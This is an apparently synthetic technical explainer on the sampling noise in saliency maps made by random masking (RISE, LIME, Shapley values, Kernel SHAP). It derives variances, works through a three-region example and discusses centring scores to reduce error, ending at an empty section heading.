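# Sampling noise in saliency maps made by random masking, and the methods proposed to reduce it

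## Estimating what each image region contributes by random masking

A saliency map scores each part of an input by how much it mattered to one output of a model. For an image classifier (a neural network that gives a photograph a probability for each class on a list), the map is usually a heat map over the photograph, with the warmest colours on the pixels that did most to raise the probability of the chosen class. A common way to make one is to hide random parts of the photograph, run the model on what remains, repeat this a few thousand times and average the results. Because the averages are estimates from a sample, a second run with new random choices gives a somewhat different map.

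In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) used such maps to examine the predictions of ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. In a photograph of several sheep, the model also detected a cow. The map for "sheep" highlighted the white sheep and the map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep, and they suggest that the training data may have contained few black sheep. In a photograph of two birds, the model gave "person" a probability of 39%, based mostly on the bird on the left. The procedure needs only a numerical output from the model, so it also works on other kinds of model. For a captioning model, they used the probability of the next word and obtained separate maps for "horse" and "carriage" in one street scene.

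### Hiding regions, and what goes in their place

Many explanation methods use a network's internals. They compute the gradient, the rate at which the score changes when a pixel changes slightly, or read the activity of a particular layer. This requires access to the weights, and some of these methods work only with certain architectures. Masking only requires running the model, so it suits a black box, a model whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose workings are not. Each run on one masked input is a query, and the number of queries someone can make is the budget.

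Gradients can also miss contributions that masking detects. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of explanation methods, illustrates this with the score $1-e^{-5x}$. The score rises by 0.993 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, but the curve has flattened by $x=1$, where its slope is only 0.034. A gradient map would therefore rate the feature as nearly irrelevant at that point, although setting $x$ back to 0 lowers the score from 0.993 to 0.

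An image classifier needs a value for every pixel, so a masking method has to fill the hidden region with something, called the baseline. Setting the region to 0 is one choice of baseline. RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, uses black. Other methods use grey, a blurred copy of the image, values from other images in a dataset, or a patch that a generative model creates to match the surroundings.

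None of these is neutral. A plain fill creates sharp edges that the model may treat as evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that an oval piece of photograph on a plain canvas could be mistaken for a balloon. Blur avoids the edges but leaves information behind. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) give mountains as an example of something large and smooth enough to survive blurring. They argue that the principled option is to average the model's output over the plausible contents of the hidden part, given the visible part. They concede that nobody has the distribution of those contents in practice and that it is often hard to estimate.

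The choice of baseline changes the quantity being estimated, so averaging over more masks does not remove its effect. Sarpong and Commey consider a score equal to the product of two features, both with the value 1. Against a baseline of 0 for both features, each gets half the credit, because the score is 0 unless both are present. Against a baseline of 1 for the first feature and 0 for the second, the second gets all the credit. Both answers are correct for their baselines, so two maps of the same model and input can differ even when neither contains random error.

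### Why hiding one region at a time falls short

The simplest procedure is occlusion, which Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus introduced for image networks in 2014. A patch slides across the image, and the map records how far the score drops at each position. The procedure involves no random choices and requires little computation. When Petsiuk and colleagues ran it for comparison, they moved a 64 by 64 pixel window 8 pixels at a time, which gives 441 positions if the window stays inside a 224 by 224 pixel image.

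Occlusion can give misleading values when regions work together. Suppose a photograph shows two dogs and the model gives "dog" the same high score as long as either is visible. Hiding either dog alone changes nothing, so occlusion gives both a value near zero, although together they account for the entire score. Covert and colleagues describe this failure for groups of correlated features in general. The opposite error occurs when the score depends on two regions both being visible, such as a wheel and a handlebar for "bicycle". Hiding either one then removes the whole score, so occlusion credits the full amount to each.

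A small example, used from here on, makes this concrete. An image has three regions, A, B and C. A region is the unit that a mask hides or keeps as a whole; in practice it is a cell of a grid or a superpixel, a patch of neighbouring pixels of similar colour. With three regions there are eight possible masks, and the model's scores are these:

| Regions kept | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
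|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

A alone scores 0.4 and B alone scores 0.1. Together they score 0.7, which is 0.2 more than their sum. C adds 0.1 when A and B are both visible and nothing otherwise. Occlusion removes one region at a time from the full image, so it measures only what each region adds when the other two are visible, which is 0.7 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.1 for C. These add up to 1.2, 50% more than the full image's score of 0.8. Showing each region by itself gives 0.4, 0.1 and 0, which add up to 0.5 and leave out the joint effects.

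To account for the joint effects, a method has to test many combinations of regions. With $d$ regions there are $2^d$ masks. Trying them all is feasible for a few regions, but a 7 by 7 grid has $2^{49}$, or about 563 trillion, which would take nearly 18,000 years at a thousand queries a second. The methods below therefore draw masks at random. Each has a target quantity, which is the exact value it would give a region if it tried every mask, and a procedure for estimating that quantity from a sample.

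### RISE: the average score when a region is visible

RISE stands for Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation. Write $v(S)$ for the model's score when a mask keeps the set of regions $S$ and fills the rest with the baseline. The RISE value of region $i$ is the expected score over all masks that keep it:

$$R_i=\mathbb{E}\left[v(S)\mid i\in S\right]=\frac{1}{P(i\in S)}\sum_{S\ni i}v(S)\,P(S)$$

Here $P(S)$ is the probability of drawing the mask that keeps $S$. The second form follows from the definition of conditional probability: masks that hide $i$ drop out of the sum, and dividing by $P(i\in S)$ rescales the probabilities of those that remain. The idea is that the score should tend to be high when the important regions are visible. To estimate the value, RISE draws $N$ masks, keeps each region with probability $p$, and computes

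$$\hat R_i=\frac{1}{Np}\sum_{n=1}^{N}v(S_n)\,m_{n,i}$$

where $m_{n,i}$ is 1 if mask $n$ keeps region $i$ and 0 if it hides it. Seen as a picture, this is a weighted average of the masks themselves, each one counting in proportion to the score the model gave under it.

In the small example with $p=0.5$, all eight masks are equally likely. Four of them keep A, with scores of 0.4, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.8, so A's target value is their mean, 0.575. The same calculation gives 0.425 for B and 0.325 for C.

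C's value looks high for a region that barely affects the score, but even a region with no effect would get the average score over all masks, which is 0.3125 here, because the other regions still contribute when it is visible. Zero on a RISE map therefore has no special meaning, and only the differences between regions carry information. Covert and colleagues connect the RISE value to the Banzhaf value, a measure from voting theory, which here is the average score with a region visible minus the average score with it hidden. RISE computes only the first average. Subtracting the second gives 0.525 for A, 0.225 for B and 0.025 for C. With a keep probability of 0.5, the two values always rank the regions in the same order, because the RISE value equals the overall average plus half the Banzhaf value.

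For real images Petsiuk and colleagues did not switch pixels on and off one by one. Scattered single-pixel changes can throw a network's score about in ways that have little to do with the content of the picture, and the number of possible masks would be $2^{50176}$ for an image of 224 by 224. Their masks come about in these steps:

1. Draw a grid of 7 by 7 cells and set each cell to 1 (keep) with probability 0.5 and otherwise to 0 (hide).
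2. Enlarge the grid with bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring cells smoothly, to slightly more than the size of the image. Each cell becomes 32 pixels wide and the whole mask 256 by 256.
3. Cut out a window of 224 by 224 at a random offset of up to one cell in each direction, so that the cell borders fall in a different place each time.
4. Multiply the image by the mask, run the model, and add the mask to the running total with the score as its weight.

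Because of the blending, a mask dims some pixels only partly, and a pixel at half brightness counts as half kept in the weighted average. The smooth borders avoid hard edges in the masked image, but they also smooth the finished map, which affects how noisy a RISE map looks. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG16, an older classifier, and 8,000 for ResNet50, numbers they chose by trial. Ignoring the random shifts, 8,000 masks cover about one in every 70 billion possible grids, and they acknowledge that the maps are sometimes noisy as a result.

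### LIME: a regression on random maskings

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin proposed in 2016, treats the same kind of data as a regression problem. It divides the image into superpixels, draws random masks over them, records the scores, and then looks for the simple additive formula that best reproduces those scores. In the formula each visible region adds a fixed amount $b_i$ to a constant $b_0$, and LIME chooses the amounts that minimise

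$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\pi(S_n)\Big(v(S_n)-b_0-\sum_{i\in S_n}b_i\Big)^2+\Omega(b_1,\dots,b_d)$$

The fitted coefficients $b_i$ make up the saliency map. The kernel $\pi$ sets how much weight each mask gets in the fit, and LIME's usual kernel gives more weight to masks that leave most of the image intact. The term $\Omega$ penalises large or numerous coefficients. A common choice penalises the sum of their absolute values, which pushes small coefficients to exactly zero, so that only a few regions have nonzero ones.

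An additive formula cannot represent a joint effect, so the regression divides each joint effect among the regions involved, and the kernel determines how. Covert and colleagues worked out the results for a regression that has no penalty and includes every mask. If all masks count equally, the coefficients are the Banzhaf values, which in the small example are again 0.525, 0.225 and 0.025. If only the full image and the masks that hide a single region count, the coefficients are the occlusion values. Two LIME maps made with different kernels therefore estimate different quantities.

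### The Shapley value: the average effect of adding a region

Lloyd Shapley's solution to the problem of dividing a joint profit among business partners, published in 1953, starts from the moment at which each partner joins. Applied to an image, it begins with everything hidden and reveals the regions one by one in a random order. Each region gets the change in score at the moment it appears. Its Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders:

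$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{d!}\sum_{\text{orderings}}\Big[v(\text{regions before }i\text{, and }i)-v(\text{regions before }i)\Big]$$

Three regions have six orderings:

| Order of appearance | Change at A | Change at B | Change at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| A, C, B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B, C, A | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 |
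| Average | 0.533 | 0.233 | 0.033 |

Every row adds up to 0.8, the score of the full image minus the score of the empty one, and so do the averages. Splitting the 0.8 directly gives the same averages. A gets 0.4 and B gets 0.1 for their individual effects, each gets half of their joint bonus of 0.2, and all three regions get a third each of the last 0.1, which appears only when all of them are visible.

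Shapley proved that only his rule has all four of these properties: the values add up to the total, regions with identical effects get identical values, a region that never changes the score gets zero, and if the score is the sum of two other scores, each region's value is the sum of its values for those two. This proof is the main reason for the method's popularity, and Covert and colleagues cite it to argue that the Shapley value gives the most complete explanation of the methods they compare. The Banzhaf values in the example add up to 0.775 and so miss the total, but when two regions merge into one, the merged region's Banzhaf value is exactly the sum of the two earlier values, which isn't always true of Shapley values. Merging A and B gives a Banzhaf value of 0.75, the sum of 0.525 and 0.225, while the pair's Shapley value drops from 0.767 to 0.75. This could matter to someone choosing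 how finely to divide an image, and Covert and colleagues allow that the better property may depend on the use.

The Banzhaf and Shapley values also weight partly hidden images differently. Most sets of regions contain about half of the regions, so the Banzhaf value, and RISE with it, mainly describes how the model behaves when about half the image is hidden. With 49 cells and a keep probability of 0.5, nearly every mask leaves between 14 and 35 cells visible. The Shapley value averages over random orderings, in which a region is equally likely to take any position. It therefore gives the same weight to what a region adds to an almost empty image, a half-empty one and an almost complete one.

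The random-ordering estimate follows directly from the definition. The procedure draws a random ordering, reveals the regions one at a time, and records the change each region makes. It then averages each region's changes over as many orderings as the query budget allows. The empty and full images need to be queried only once each, and every ordering needs $d-1$ more queries. With 49 cells, that is 48 queries per ordering, so the 8,000 queries of a typical RISE map are enough for 166 orderings.

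Kernel SHAP, from a 2017 paper by Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, reaches the same target by way of LIME's regression. It drops the penalty and uses the kernel

$$\pi(S)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

where $|S|$ is the number of regions that the mask keeps and $\binom{d}{|S|}$ the number of masks that keep that many. For the empty and the full image the formula divides by zero. Kernel SHAP handles these two as conditions that the fit must meet exactly: the constant $b_0$ equals the score of the empty image, and the constant plus all the coefficients equals the score of the full one. If every mask enters the regression, the coefficients are the Shapley values. In the small example the kernel gives the same weight, one third, to each of the six remaining masks, and the fit does return 0.533, 0.233 and 0.033.

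With more regions, the weights become very uneven. For 49 cells, the 49 masks that keep a single cell have a combined weight of 1, while the roughly 63 trillion masks that keep 24 cells have a combined weight of 0.08. In practice, Kernel SHAP samples masks according to these weights and fits the regression to the sample. It can use any combination of queries and does not have to follow an ordering from beginning to end.

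Here are the exact values for the small example side by side, with no sampling involved:

| Region | Occlusion | RISE, $p=0.5$ | Banzhaf (regression with equal weights) | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.575 | 0.525 | 0.533 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.425 | 0.225 | 0.233 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.325 | 0.025 | 0.033 |

All of them put A first and C last, but they don't always agree, as the example with the two dogs showed.

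### The same example with only four masks

Now suppose that the budget is four queries, and that the random draw happens to produce these masks:

| Mask | Regions kept | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, C | 0.4 |
| 2 | B | 0.1 |
| 3 | A, B, C | 0.8 |
| 4 | A, C | 0.4 |

With $N=4$ and $p=0.5$, RISE's formula adds up the scores of the masks that keep a region and divides by 2. The estimate is $(0.4+0.8+0.4)/2=0.8$ for A, $(0.1+0.8)/2=0.45$ for B, and $(0.4+0.8+0.4)/2=0.8$ for C. C is nearly useless and has the lowest exact value of the three, but it ties with A, well above B, because every mask that kept A also kept C, so A's contribution to the scores was also credited to C. The differences between these estimates and the exact values of 0.575, 0.425 and 0.325 are sampling error.

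Part of the error comes from dividing by the number of masks expected to keep a region (two) when three of the four kept A and C. Dividing by the actual count lowers A and C to 0.533 each and leaves B at 0.45, which makes the sizes more accurate but leaves A and C tied. Regression can't separate A from C either, because no mask shows one without the other. The best additive fit assigns 0.4 to B and 0.7 to A and C jointly, and any division of the 0.7 fits equally well.

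A different seed, the number that fixes the random draws, would have given different masks. If they had been AB, C, ABC and AB, the same formula would have given 1.1 for A, 1.1 for B and 0.4 for C. C now correctly ranks last, but B ties with A, and both values exceed the highest score the model ever gives. Someone who saw only one of these maps could not tell from it which regions' colours reflected their real contributions. Four masks is a very small number, and the next section covers how quickly the error shrinks as the number grows.

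### Scoring a finished map

Exact values are available for comparison with three regions but not with a real photograph, and even exact values would not show whether the target quantity was a good one to compute. Researchers therefore also test maps indirectly. Some tests aim to measure faithfulness, which is how well a map reflects what the model relies on, rather than what looks right to people. For example, if a classifier recognises cars partly by the road beneath them, a faithful map will highlight some road, even if people expect only the car to be highlighted. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced two such tests, deletion and insertion, and also used an older test, the pointing game, which relies on human judgement.

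To compute the deletion score, one sets pixels to a constant value in steps, starting with those the map ranks highest, and records the class probability after each step. The score is the area under the curve of class probability against the share of pixels removed. A lower score is better, because the probability should drop early if the ranking is faithful.

To compute the insertion score, one starts with a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels in the same order, highest first. The score is again the area under the curve, but here higher is better.

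The pointing game counts a hit when the map's highest point lies inside a human annotator's box around the object. The score is the share of hits, averaged over the object classes in the dataset.

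## Why a finite number of masks leaves noise in the map

In 2018, Petsiuk and colleagues attributed the noise in some of their RISE maps to "sampling approximation" and noticed it especially in images containing objects of different sizes. Their appendix shows two examples in which RISE highlighted the more important features but also left coloured patches in the background, which they attribute "in part" to using only a subset of the masks. Object size probably accounts for some of the rest, because every mask uses the same 7 by 7 grid and one cell size can't suit both a large object and a small one. Using more masks would not fix this. The size of the noise that does come from sampling can be calculated from the arithmetic of averages.

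### The variance of one RISE value

The RISE estimate for region $i$ is an average of $N$ terms, one for each mask. A mask that keeps the region contributes its score divided by the keep probability $p$, and a mask that hides the region contributes 0. If we assume for now that every region is either fully visible or fully hidden, and that the masks are drawn independently, the variance of the average is the variance of a single term divided by $N$.

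Write the single term as $X=v(S)\,m_i/p$, with $m_i$ equal to 1 or 0 as before. Its mean is the target quantity $R_i$. Let $\sigma_i^2$ be the variance of the score among the masks that keep the region. The mean of a squared quantity is its variance plus the square of its mean, and a mask keeps the region with probability $p$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[X^2]=\frac{p\,\mathbb{E}\left[v(S)^2\mid i\in S\right]}{p^2}=\frac{\sigma_i^2+R_i^2}{p}$$

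Subtracting $R_i^2$ gives the variance of $X$, and dividing by $N$ gives the variance of the estimate:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat R_i)=\frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{\sigma_i^2}{p}+\frac{R_i^2(1-p)}{p}\right]$$

The first term arises because the other visible regions vary from mask to mask. Two masks that both keep region $i$ can give very different scores depending on what else is visible, so the average over a sample of such masks differs from the average over all of them.

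The second term comes from chance variation in how many masks keep the region. As in the four-mask example, RISE divides by the expected number, $Np$, so a region kept by more masks than expected looks brighter, even if the model ignores it.

For a region with a target value of 0.4, a standard deviation of 0.2 among the scores, $p=0.5$ and $N=4{,}000$, the first term is $0.04/0.5=0.08$ and the second is 0.16. The variance of the estimate is their sum divided by 4,000, or 0.00006, so its standard deviation is about 0.0077. Two thirds of the variance comes from the second term. The expected number of masks that keep the region is 2,000, with a standard deviation of about 32, and 32 extra masks raise the estimate by 1.6%, from 0.4 to about 0.406.

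The variance is proportional to $1/N$, so the standard deviation is proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$. Halving the standard deviation from 0.0077 to 0.0039 takes four times as many queries, 16,000 instead of 4,000. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, derive the same $1/N$ rate for a closely related average of masks multiplied by scores, and show that its errors approach a normal distribution as the sample grows. With 4,000 queries, about 95% of estimates should then fall within two standard deviations of the target, between roughly 0.385 and 0.415.

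### Why the number of possible masks matters less than it seems

Petsiuk and colleagues tried only a tiny fraction of the $2^{49}$ masks that a 7 by 7 grid allows. The total number of possible masks does not appear in the variance formula, though they argued that a larger set needs a larger sample. An opinion poll of a thousand people likewise has nearly the same precision for a town as for a large country.

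Finer grids give noisier maps because each region is smaller and affects the score less, while the error in its value stays about the same. Suppose the full image scores 0.8, the empty one scores 0, and 25 of the 49 cells contribute equally while the others contribute nothing. Each useful cell then adds 0.032 to the score. With $p=0.5$, its RISE value exceeds that of a useless cell by half as much, 0.016. With 4,000 masks, a given useless cell would outrank a given useful one about 4% of the time. On a 14 by 14 grid with half the cells useful, the difference in RISE value shrinks to 0.004 and that chance rises to about 32%.

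If the scores kept the same mean and spread, raising the keep probability from $p=0.5$ to $p=0.9$ would reduce the map's noise but reduce its contrast more. The factor $(1-p)/p$ in the second term falls from 1 to 0.11, which would halve the standard deviation in the worked case, to 0.0039. However, the gap between a useful region and a useless one is $(1-p)$ times the region's effect, so it would shrink to a fifth of its former size.

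### Noise in the comparison between two regions

A reader of a RISE map compares regions, so the error in the difference between two values matters more than the error in either one. Part of the error in each value is common to all regions. If the sampled masks happen to give high scores, the whole map shifts upwards but its pattern stays the same. In the worked case, the difference between two regions with equal targets has a standard deviation of 0.010, slightly less than the 0.011 that two unrelated errors would produce.

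In the three-region example of the previous section, the exact RISE values of A and C differ by 0.25. With four masks, the standard deviation of the estimated difference is 0.26, about as large as the difference itself, so the tie between A and C in the first draw was not surprising. Reducing the standard deviation to a fifth of the difference would take 107 masks, even though only eight different masks exist for this image.

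This comparison is so noisy because RISE multiplies masks by whole scores instead of measuring changes in the score. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) describes the same trade-off for the Shapley and Banzhaf values. If an estimator subtracts the scores of two masks that differ in one region, its variance depends on the square of that difference, but it uses two queries for a single region. If an estimator uses every query for every region, its variance depends on the square of the score itself, which is generally much larger.

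The square of the score can be very large when the output is not a probability. In *GeoXplain*, Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues (2026) made RISE maps for Aurora, a neural network that forecasts the weather. One test case was a forecast of the air temperature about 5.5 kilometres above the North Atlantic, which is typically about 260 kelvin. Smoothing the input fields for temperature, humidity and pressure height changed this forecast by only 0.52 kelvin. With 1,024 masks and $p=0.5$, the second term alone would give the original RISE formula a standard deviation of about 8 kelvin. Koprolin and colleagues used a version that first subtracts the average score, a correction covered in the next section with the more efficient estimators.

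### The error of random orderings and regressions

The random-ordering estimate of a Shapley value has a simpler variance. If a region's effect varies across orderings with a standard deviation of $\tau_i$, then $K$ orderings give

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi_i)=\frac{\tau_i^2}{K}$$

There is no second term, because each ordering measures each region exactly once. But each ordering of 49 regions takes 50 queries, including those for the empty and full images, so 4,000 queries cover only 80 orderings (83 if those two scores are reused). If a region's effect has a spread of 0.1, its estimate then has a standard deviation of about 0.011.

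That is higher than the 0.0077 of the RISE value, but the two values are on different scales. A region that adds 0.1 to the score has a Shapley value of 0.1, but its RISE value at $p=0.5$ is only 0.05 above that of a useless region. A background region that never changes the score has $\tau_i=0$, so its estimated Shapley value is exactly 0 in every sample. RISE gives the same region a noisy value like any other, which helps to explain the background patches in its maps.

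In the three-region example, one complete ordering takes four queries: the empty image, the full image and two partly masked images. A receives more credit than C in all six possible orderings. With the same number of queries, RISE produced a difference between A and C that was barely distinguishable from noise.

Regression estimates are harder to analyse. In Kernel SHAP, the sampled masks determine both the equations and the scores they have to fit, and the errors in the two interact. Covert and Lee therefore measured the error directly by explaining one prediction of an income model 250 times. Nearly all the error was variance rather than bias. The variance multiplied by the number of samples stayed constant as the sample grew, which suggests that the $1/N$ rate holds here too.

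The results of Koprolin and colleagues allow a similar check for RISE. Their maps from two separate draws of masks had an average correlation of 0.06 with 32 masks and 0.68 with 1,024. If the error variance is proportional to $1/N$, the correlation between two such maps should be

$$\rho(N)=\frac{N}{N+c}$$

where the constant $c$ is the number of masks at which noise and real variation across the map are equally large. The figure for 1,024 masks implies that $c$ is about 480. For 32 masks the formula then predicts 0.06, as observed. A correlation of 0.95 would take about 9,000 masks. This is one constant checked against one further number, averaged over a few test cases, but the agreement is close.

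They also report a "self-correlation" that rises from 0.30 to 1.00 over the same range. This appears to compare each intermediate map with the final map from the same run, and the same constant predicts 0.30 for 32 masks. Such a comparison always ends at 1 because the last map is compared with itself. Even when a map has stopped changing on screen, a new seed may still alter it considerably.

### Why the noise looks like objects

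The variance formula is only approximate for the masks that RISE uses, because blending and shifting their cells leaves many pixels partly masked. Blending moves mask values towards the middle of their range. This reduces their variance, averaged over all positions of a pixel relative to the grid, from 0.25 to about 0.11, so the second term of the formula falls by more than half. Blending also blurs the exact map, so some of the contrast between neighbouring areas disappears along with the noise.

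More importantly, blending changes the shape of the noise. With a hard, fixed grid, errors would appear as 49 flat squares, and a viewer could see that the pattern came from the procedure. With blended masks, nearby pixels almost always receive similar mask values, so their errors are similar too. Apart from the common shift of the whole map, the errors of two pixels on the same row have a correlation of about 0.72 at 16 pixels (half a cell) and 0.25 at one cell, falling to zero at two cells. The noise therefore forms smooth blobs roughly 30 to 60 pixels across in an image 224 pixels wide, a plausible size for a head or a wheel.

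*Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models* (2020) explains the blending by the intuition that pixels near an important pixel are often important too. This is reasonable for photographs of objects, but it means that RISE maps are smooth by assumption, so a smooth patch is not evidence that the model responded to something there. Independent errors in single pixels would look like television static, and most people would discount them.

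Researchers who study human vision have the same problem and usually treat it more strictly. In the "bubbles" technique, people judge pictures seen through randomly placed holes, and the analyst compares the masks that led to correct answers with those that led to errors. *Features and Extra-Striate Body Area Representations of Diagnostic Body Parts* used the technique to study how people recognize anger and fear from bodies. The analysis smoothed the resulting map, converted it to z scores (distances from the average in standard deviations), and counted a cluster of pixels as a finding only if it passed a statistical test with a significance threshold of 5%.

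*Comparative observer effects in 2D and 3D localization tasks* describes a related technique in which people search for a target in images full of random noise. Averaging the noise from trials with wrong answers shows what misled them. Because neighbouring noise pixels are correlated, the analysis first filters the images with the inverse of the noise's covariance, so that a pixel does not appear important merely because it resembles its neighbour. The resulting maps can still be quite noisy, partly because this filter can amplify errors in fine detail. Smoothing then reduces the noise, but a RISE map is already smooth, so more smoothing would only make its blobs larger.

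### What the colour scale does to small differences

Heat-map software commonly gives the lowest value in a map the coldest colour and the highest value the warmest. Koprolin and colleagues' viewer also rescales each map, but it keeps zero in the middle of the scale when a map has both positive and negative values. Rescaling makes weak patterns visible, but the colours no longer show how weak they are.

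Suppose all 49 regions of an image have an exact RISE value of 0.4, so the correct map is a single colour. With 4,000 hard masks and the same spread of scores as before, the part of the error that differs between regions has a standard deviation of about 0.007. The highest and lowest of 49 independent normal errors are typically 4.5 standard deviations apart, which is about 0.03 here. The estimates therefore run from roughly 0.385 to 0.415, and the colour scale stretches this range from deep blue to bright red. If the exact value of one region differed from the rest by 0.3, the same noise would cover only about a tenth of the scale and look like faint unevenness in the background.

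A map with almost no evidence from the model can thus look as decisive as one with strong evidence. This happens most easily when the model relies on many small cues spread over the image, or when the map is for an unlikely class whose score hardly changes under any mask. Printing the map's lowest and highest values next to the colour bar would at least let readers notice this.

Covert and Lee suggest sampling until the largest standard deviation among the estimates falls below a set fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest values. They proposed this rule for Shapley values, but it also applies to RISE. If the standard deviation is 0.0077 at 4,000 masks, meeting the 1% threshold would take about 27,000 masks for a true gap of 0.3 and about 960,000 for a gap of 0.05, because the required number grows with the inverse square of the gap.

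### When the score itself is random

The calculations above assume that the same masked image always gets the same score. This no longer holds if the method fills hidden regions with random values from other data, as Kernel SHAP commonly does, or if the model's output is random. The law of total variance splits the variance of a score $y$ into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y)=\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[y\mid S]\big)+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(y\mid S)\big]$$

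The first part is the variation between masks, after averaging over the random fills or outputs for each mask. The second is the variation that remains when the mask is held fixed, averaged over masks, and is written $\omega_i^2$ for the masks that keep region $i$. If RISE makes one fresh random draw per query, $\omega_i^2$ adds to $\sigma_i^2$ in the variance formula.

It may seem sensible to query each mask several times and average out the randomness before moving on. With $K$ draws for each of $N$ masks, the variance becomes

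$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat R_i)=\frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{\sigma_i^2+\omega_i^2/K}{p}+\frac{R_i^2(1-p)}{p}\right]$$

at a cost of $NK$ queries. Let the random fills have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the other numbers be as before. Spending 4,000 queries on 4,000 different masks gives a standard deviation of 0.0089. Spending them on 400 masks with ten fills each gives 0.025, nearly three times as much, because repeating a mask reduces only one of the three terms. For a fixed number of queries, a new mask with every new fill is always at least as good.

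Covert and Lee found the same in practice for two methods that explain a model's behaviour over a whole dataset. Their estimators drew a new data point with each mask. Averaging each mask's score over the data before using it instead was so slow that they could not run it to convergence.

When every mask uses the same random fill, adding masks brings the map closer to the exact map for that fill but does not reduce the differences between fills. If a region's exact value has a standard deviation of 0.03 across fills, the total standard deviation is 0.031 with 4,000 masks and would still be 0.03 with an unlimited number.

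*Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (Jia and Pei, 2026) measured both layers of noise in a setting without images. It estimated how much each of ten groups of white wines contributed to a model that predicts quality, using Shapley values over random samples of wines from each group. Going from 10 to 200 fresh samples reduced the variance of the estimates by 94%, close to the 95% that the $1/N$ rate predicts. Using ten times as many orderings within each of the 200 samples reduced the remaining variance by only 41%, because most of it came from the choice of wines.

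They then drew one limited pool of wines per group and took all later samples from it. With 1,000 orderings per sample, the variance fell up to 50 samples and then levelled off. At 200 samples it was nearly six times as high as with fresh wines. These figures are rough because they come from only five repetitions, but the law of total variance predicts this kind of floor when part of the randomness stays fixed.

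Language models usually choose each word at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different answers. *llmSHAP* (2025) points out that this can break some of the properties that define the Shapley value. A word with no influence should get a value of zero, but if the model runs once with the word and once without it, the two answers may differ by chance, and that difference is attributed to the word. Storing the first answer for each masked prompt and reusing it makes the values consistent. But the whole map then depends on one random draw of answers, and sampling more orderings does not reduce the error from that draw.

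Some models, such as Gaussian processes, predict a probability distribution instead of a single number, so their output includes a measure of uncertainty. *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes* (2025) computes Shapley values and their variance for FANOVA Gaussian processes without sampling masks. The remaining variance comes from the model's uncertainty about the quantity it predicts, so sampling more masks would not reduce it.

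## Keeping the same target and sampling it more efficiently

In the worked RISE calculation, two thirds of the variance came from chance differences in how many masks kept each region. Those differences don't depend on the model, and researchers can correct for them if they know the keep probability. This is the best argument for treating the noise as a statistical problem. If the target quantity is the right one, whether a RISE value or a Shapley value, a better estimator brings the map closer to it without changing what the colours mean. Many of the improvements need no extra queries. On small problems, researchers can measure the gain directly by comparing the estimates with exact values.

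### Subtracting the average score

RISE multiplies each mask by its whole score. Suppose we subtract a constant $c$ from every score before multiplying, and add it back to the finished map:

$$\hat R_i^{(c)}=c+\frac{1}{Np}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(v(S_n)-c\big)\,m_{n,i}$$

The target is the same for every $c$, because $m_{n,i}/p$ averages 1 over all masks. Repeating the earlier variance calculation with $v-c$ in place of $v$ gives

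$$\mathrm{Var}\big(\hat R_i^{(c)}\big)=\frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{\sigma_i^2}{p}+\frac{(R_i-c)^2(1-p)}{p}\right]$$

The original RISE has $c=0$. The second term vanishes when $c$ equals the region's own target value, and it almost vanishes when $c$ is the average score over the sampled masks, because the RISE values of one image usually lie close to that average. In the worked case, the standard deviation falls from 0.0077 to about 0.0045. The original formula would need 12,000 masks instead of 4,000 to match this. Dividing by the actual number of masks that kept the region, instead of the expected number, has nearly the same effect.

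Comparisons between regions improve even more. For two regions with equal targets, the standard deviation of the estimated difference falls from 0.010 to 0.0045, a reduction that would otherwise take five times as many masks. In the weather forecasts of Koprolin and colleagues, where the scores are around 260 kelvin, the second term alone contributed about 8 kelvin of noise. If the masked forecasts stay within half a kelvin of their average, subtracting that average reduces the total noise to about 0.02 kelvin.

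The gain depends on how much the scores vary. In the previous section's 14 by 14 grid, half the cells contributed equally and additively to the score, and a useless cell had a 32% chance of outranking a useful one. Centring the scores reduces that chance to about three in a million. But a purely additive score varies little from mask to mask, with a standard deviation of only 0.04 here. If joint effects raised the standard deviation to 0.2, the chance would be 18% even with centred scores.

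In the three-region example, centring lowers the standard deviation of the difference between A and C from 0.26 to 0.15 with four masks. Reducing the standard deviation to a fifth of the true difference takes 35 masks with centring, compared with 107 without it. Centring could not have helped in the unlucky draw where every mask hid either both A and C or neither.

Statisticians call a quantity like $m_{n,i}/p$ a control variate. Its exact average is known, so we can measure the error in its sample average and use that to correct a related error we can't measure directly. The best correction multiplies the variance by $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two errors, so a correlation of 0.9 removes 81% of the variance and 0.5 removes 25%. Jeremy Goldwasser and Giles Hooker applied this to Shapley values in 2023. They approximate the model near the input by a simpler function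 whose Shapley values have an exact formula, run the same sampling procedure on both, and subtract the error they observe for the approximation. Their approximation uses the model's derivatives, so a strict black box needs a different approximation.

### What "debiased" RISE changes

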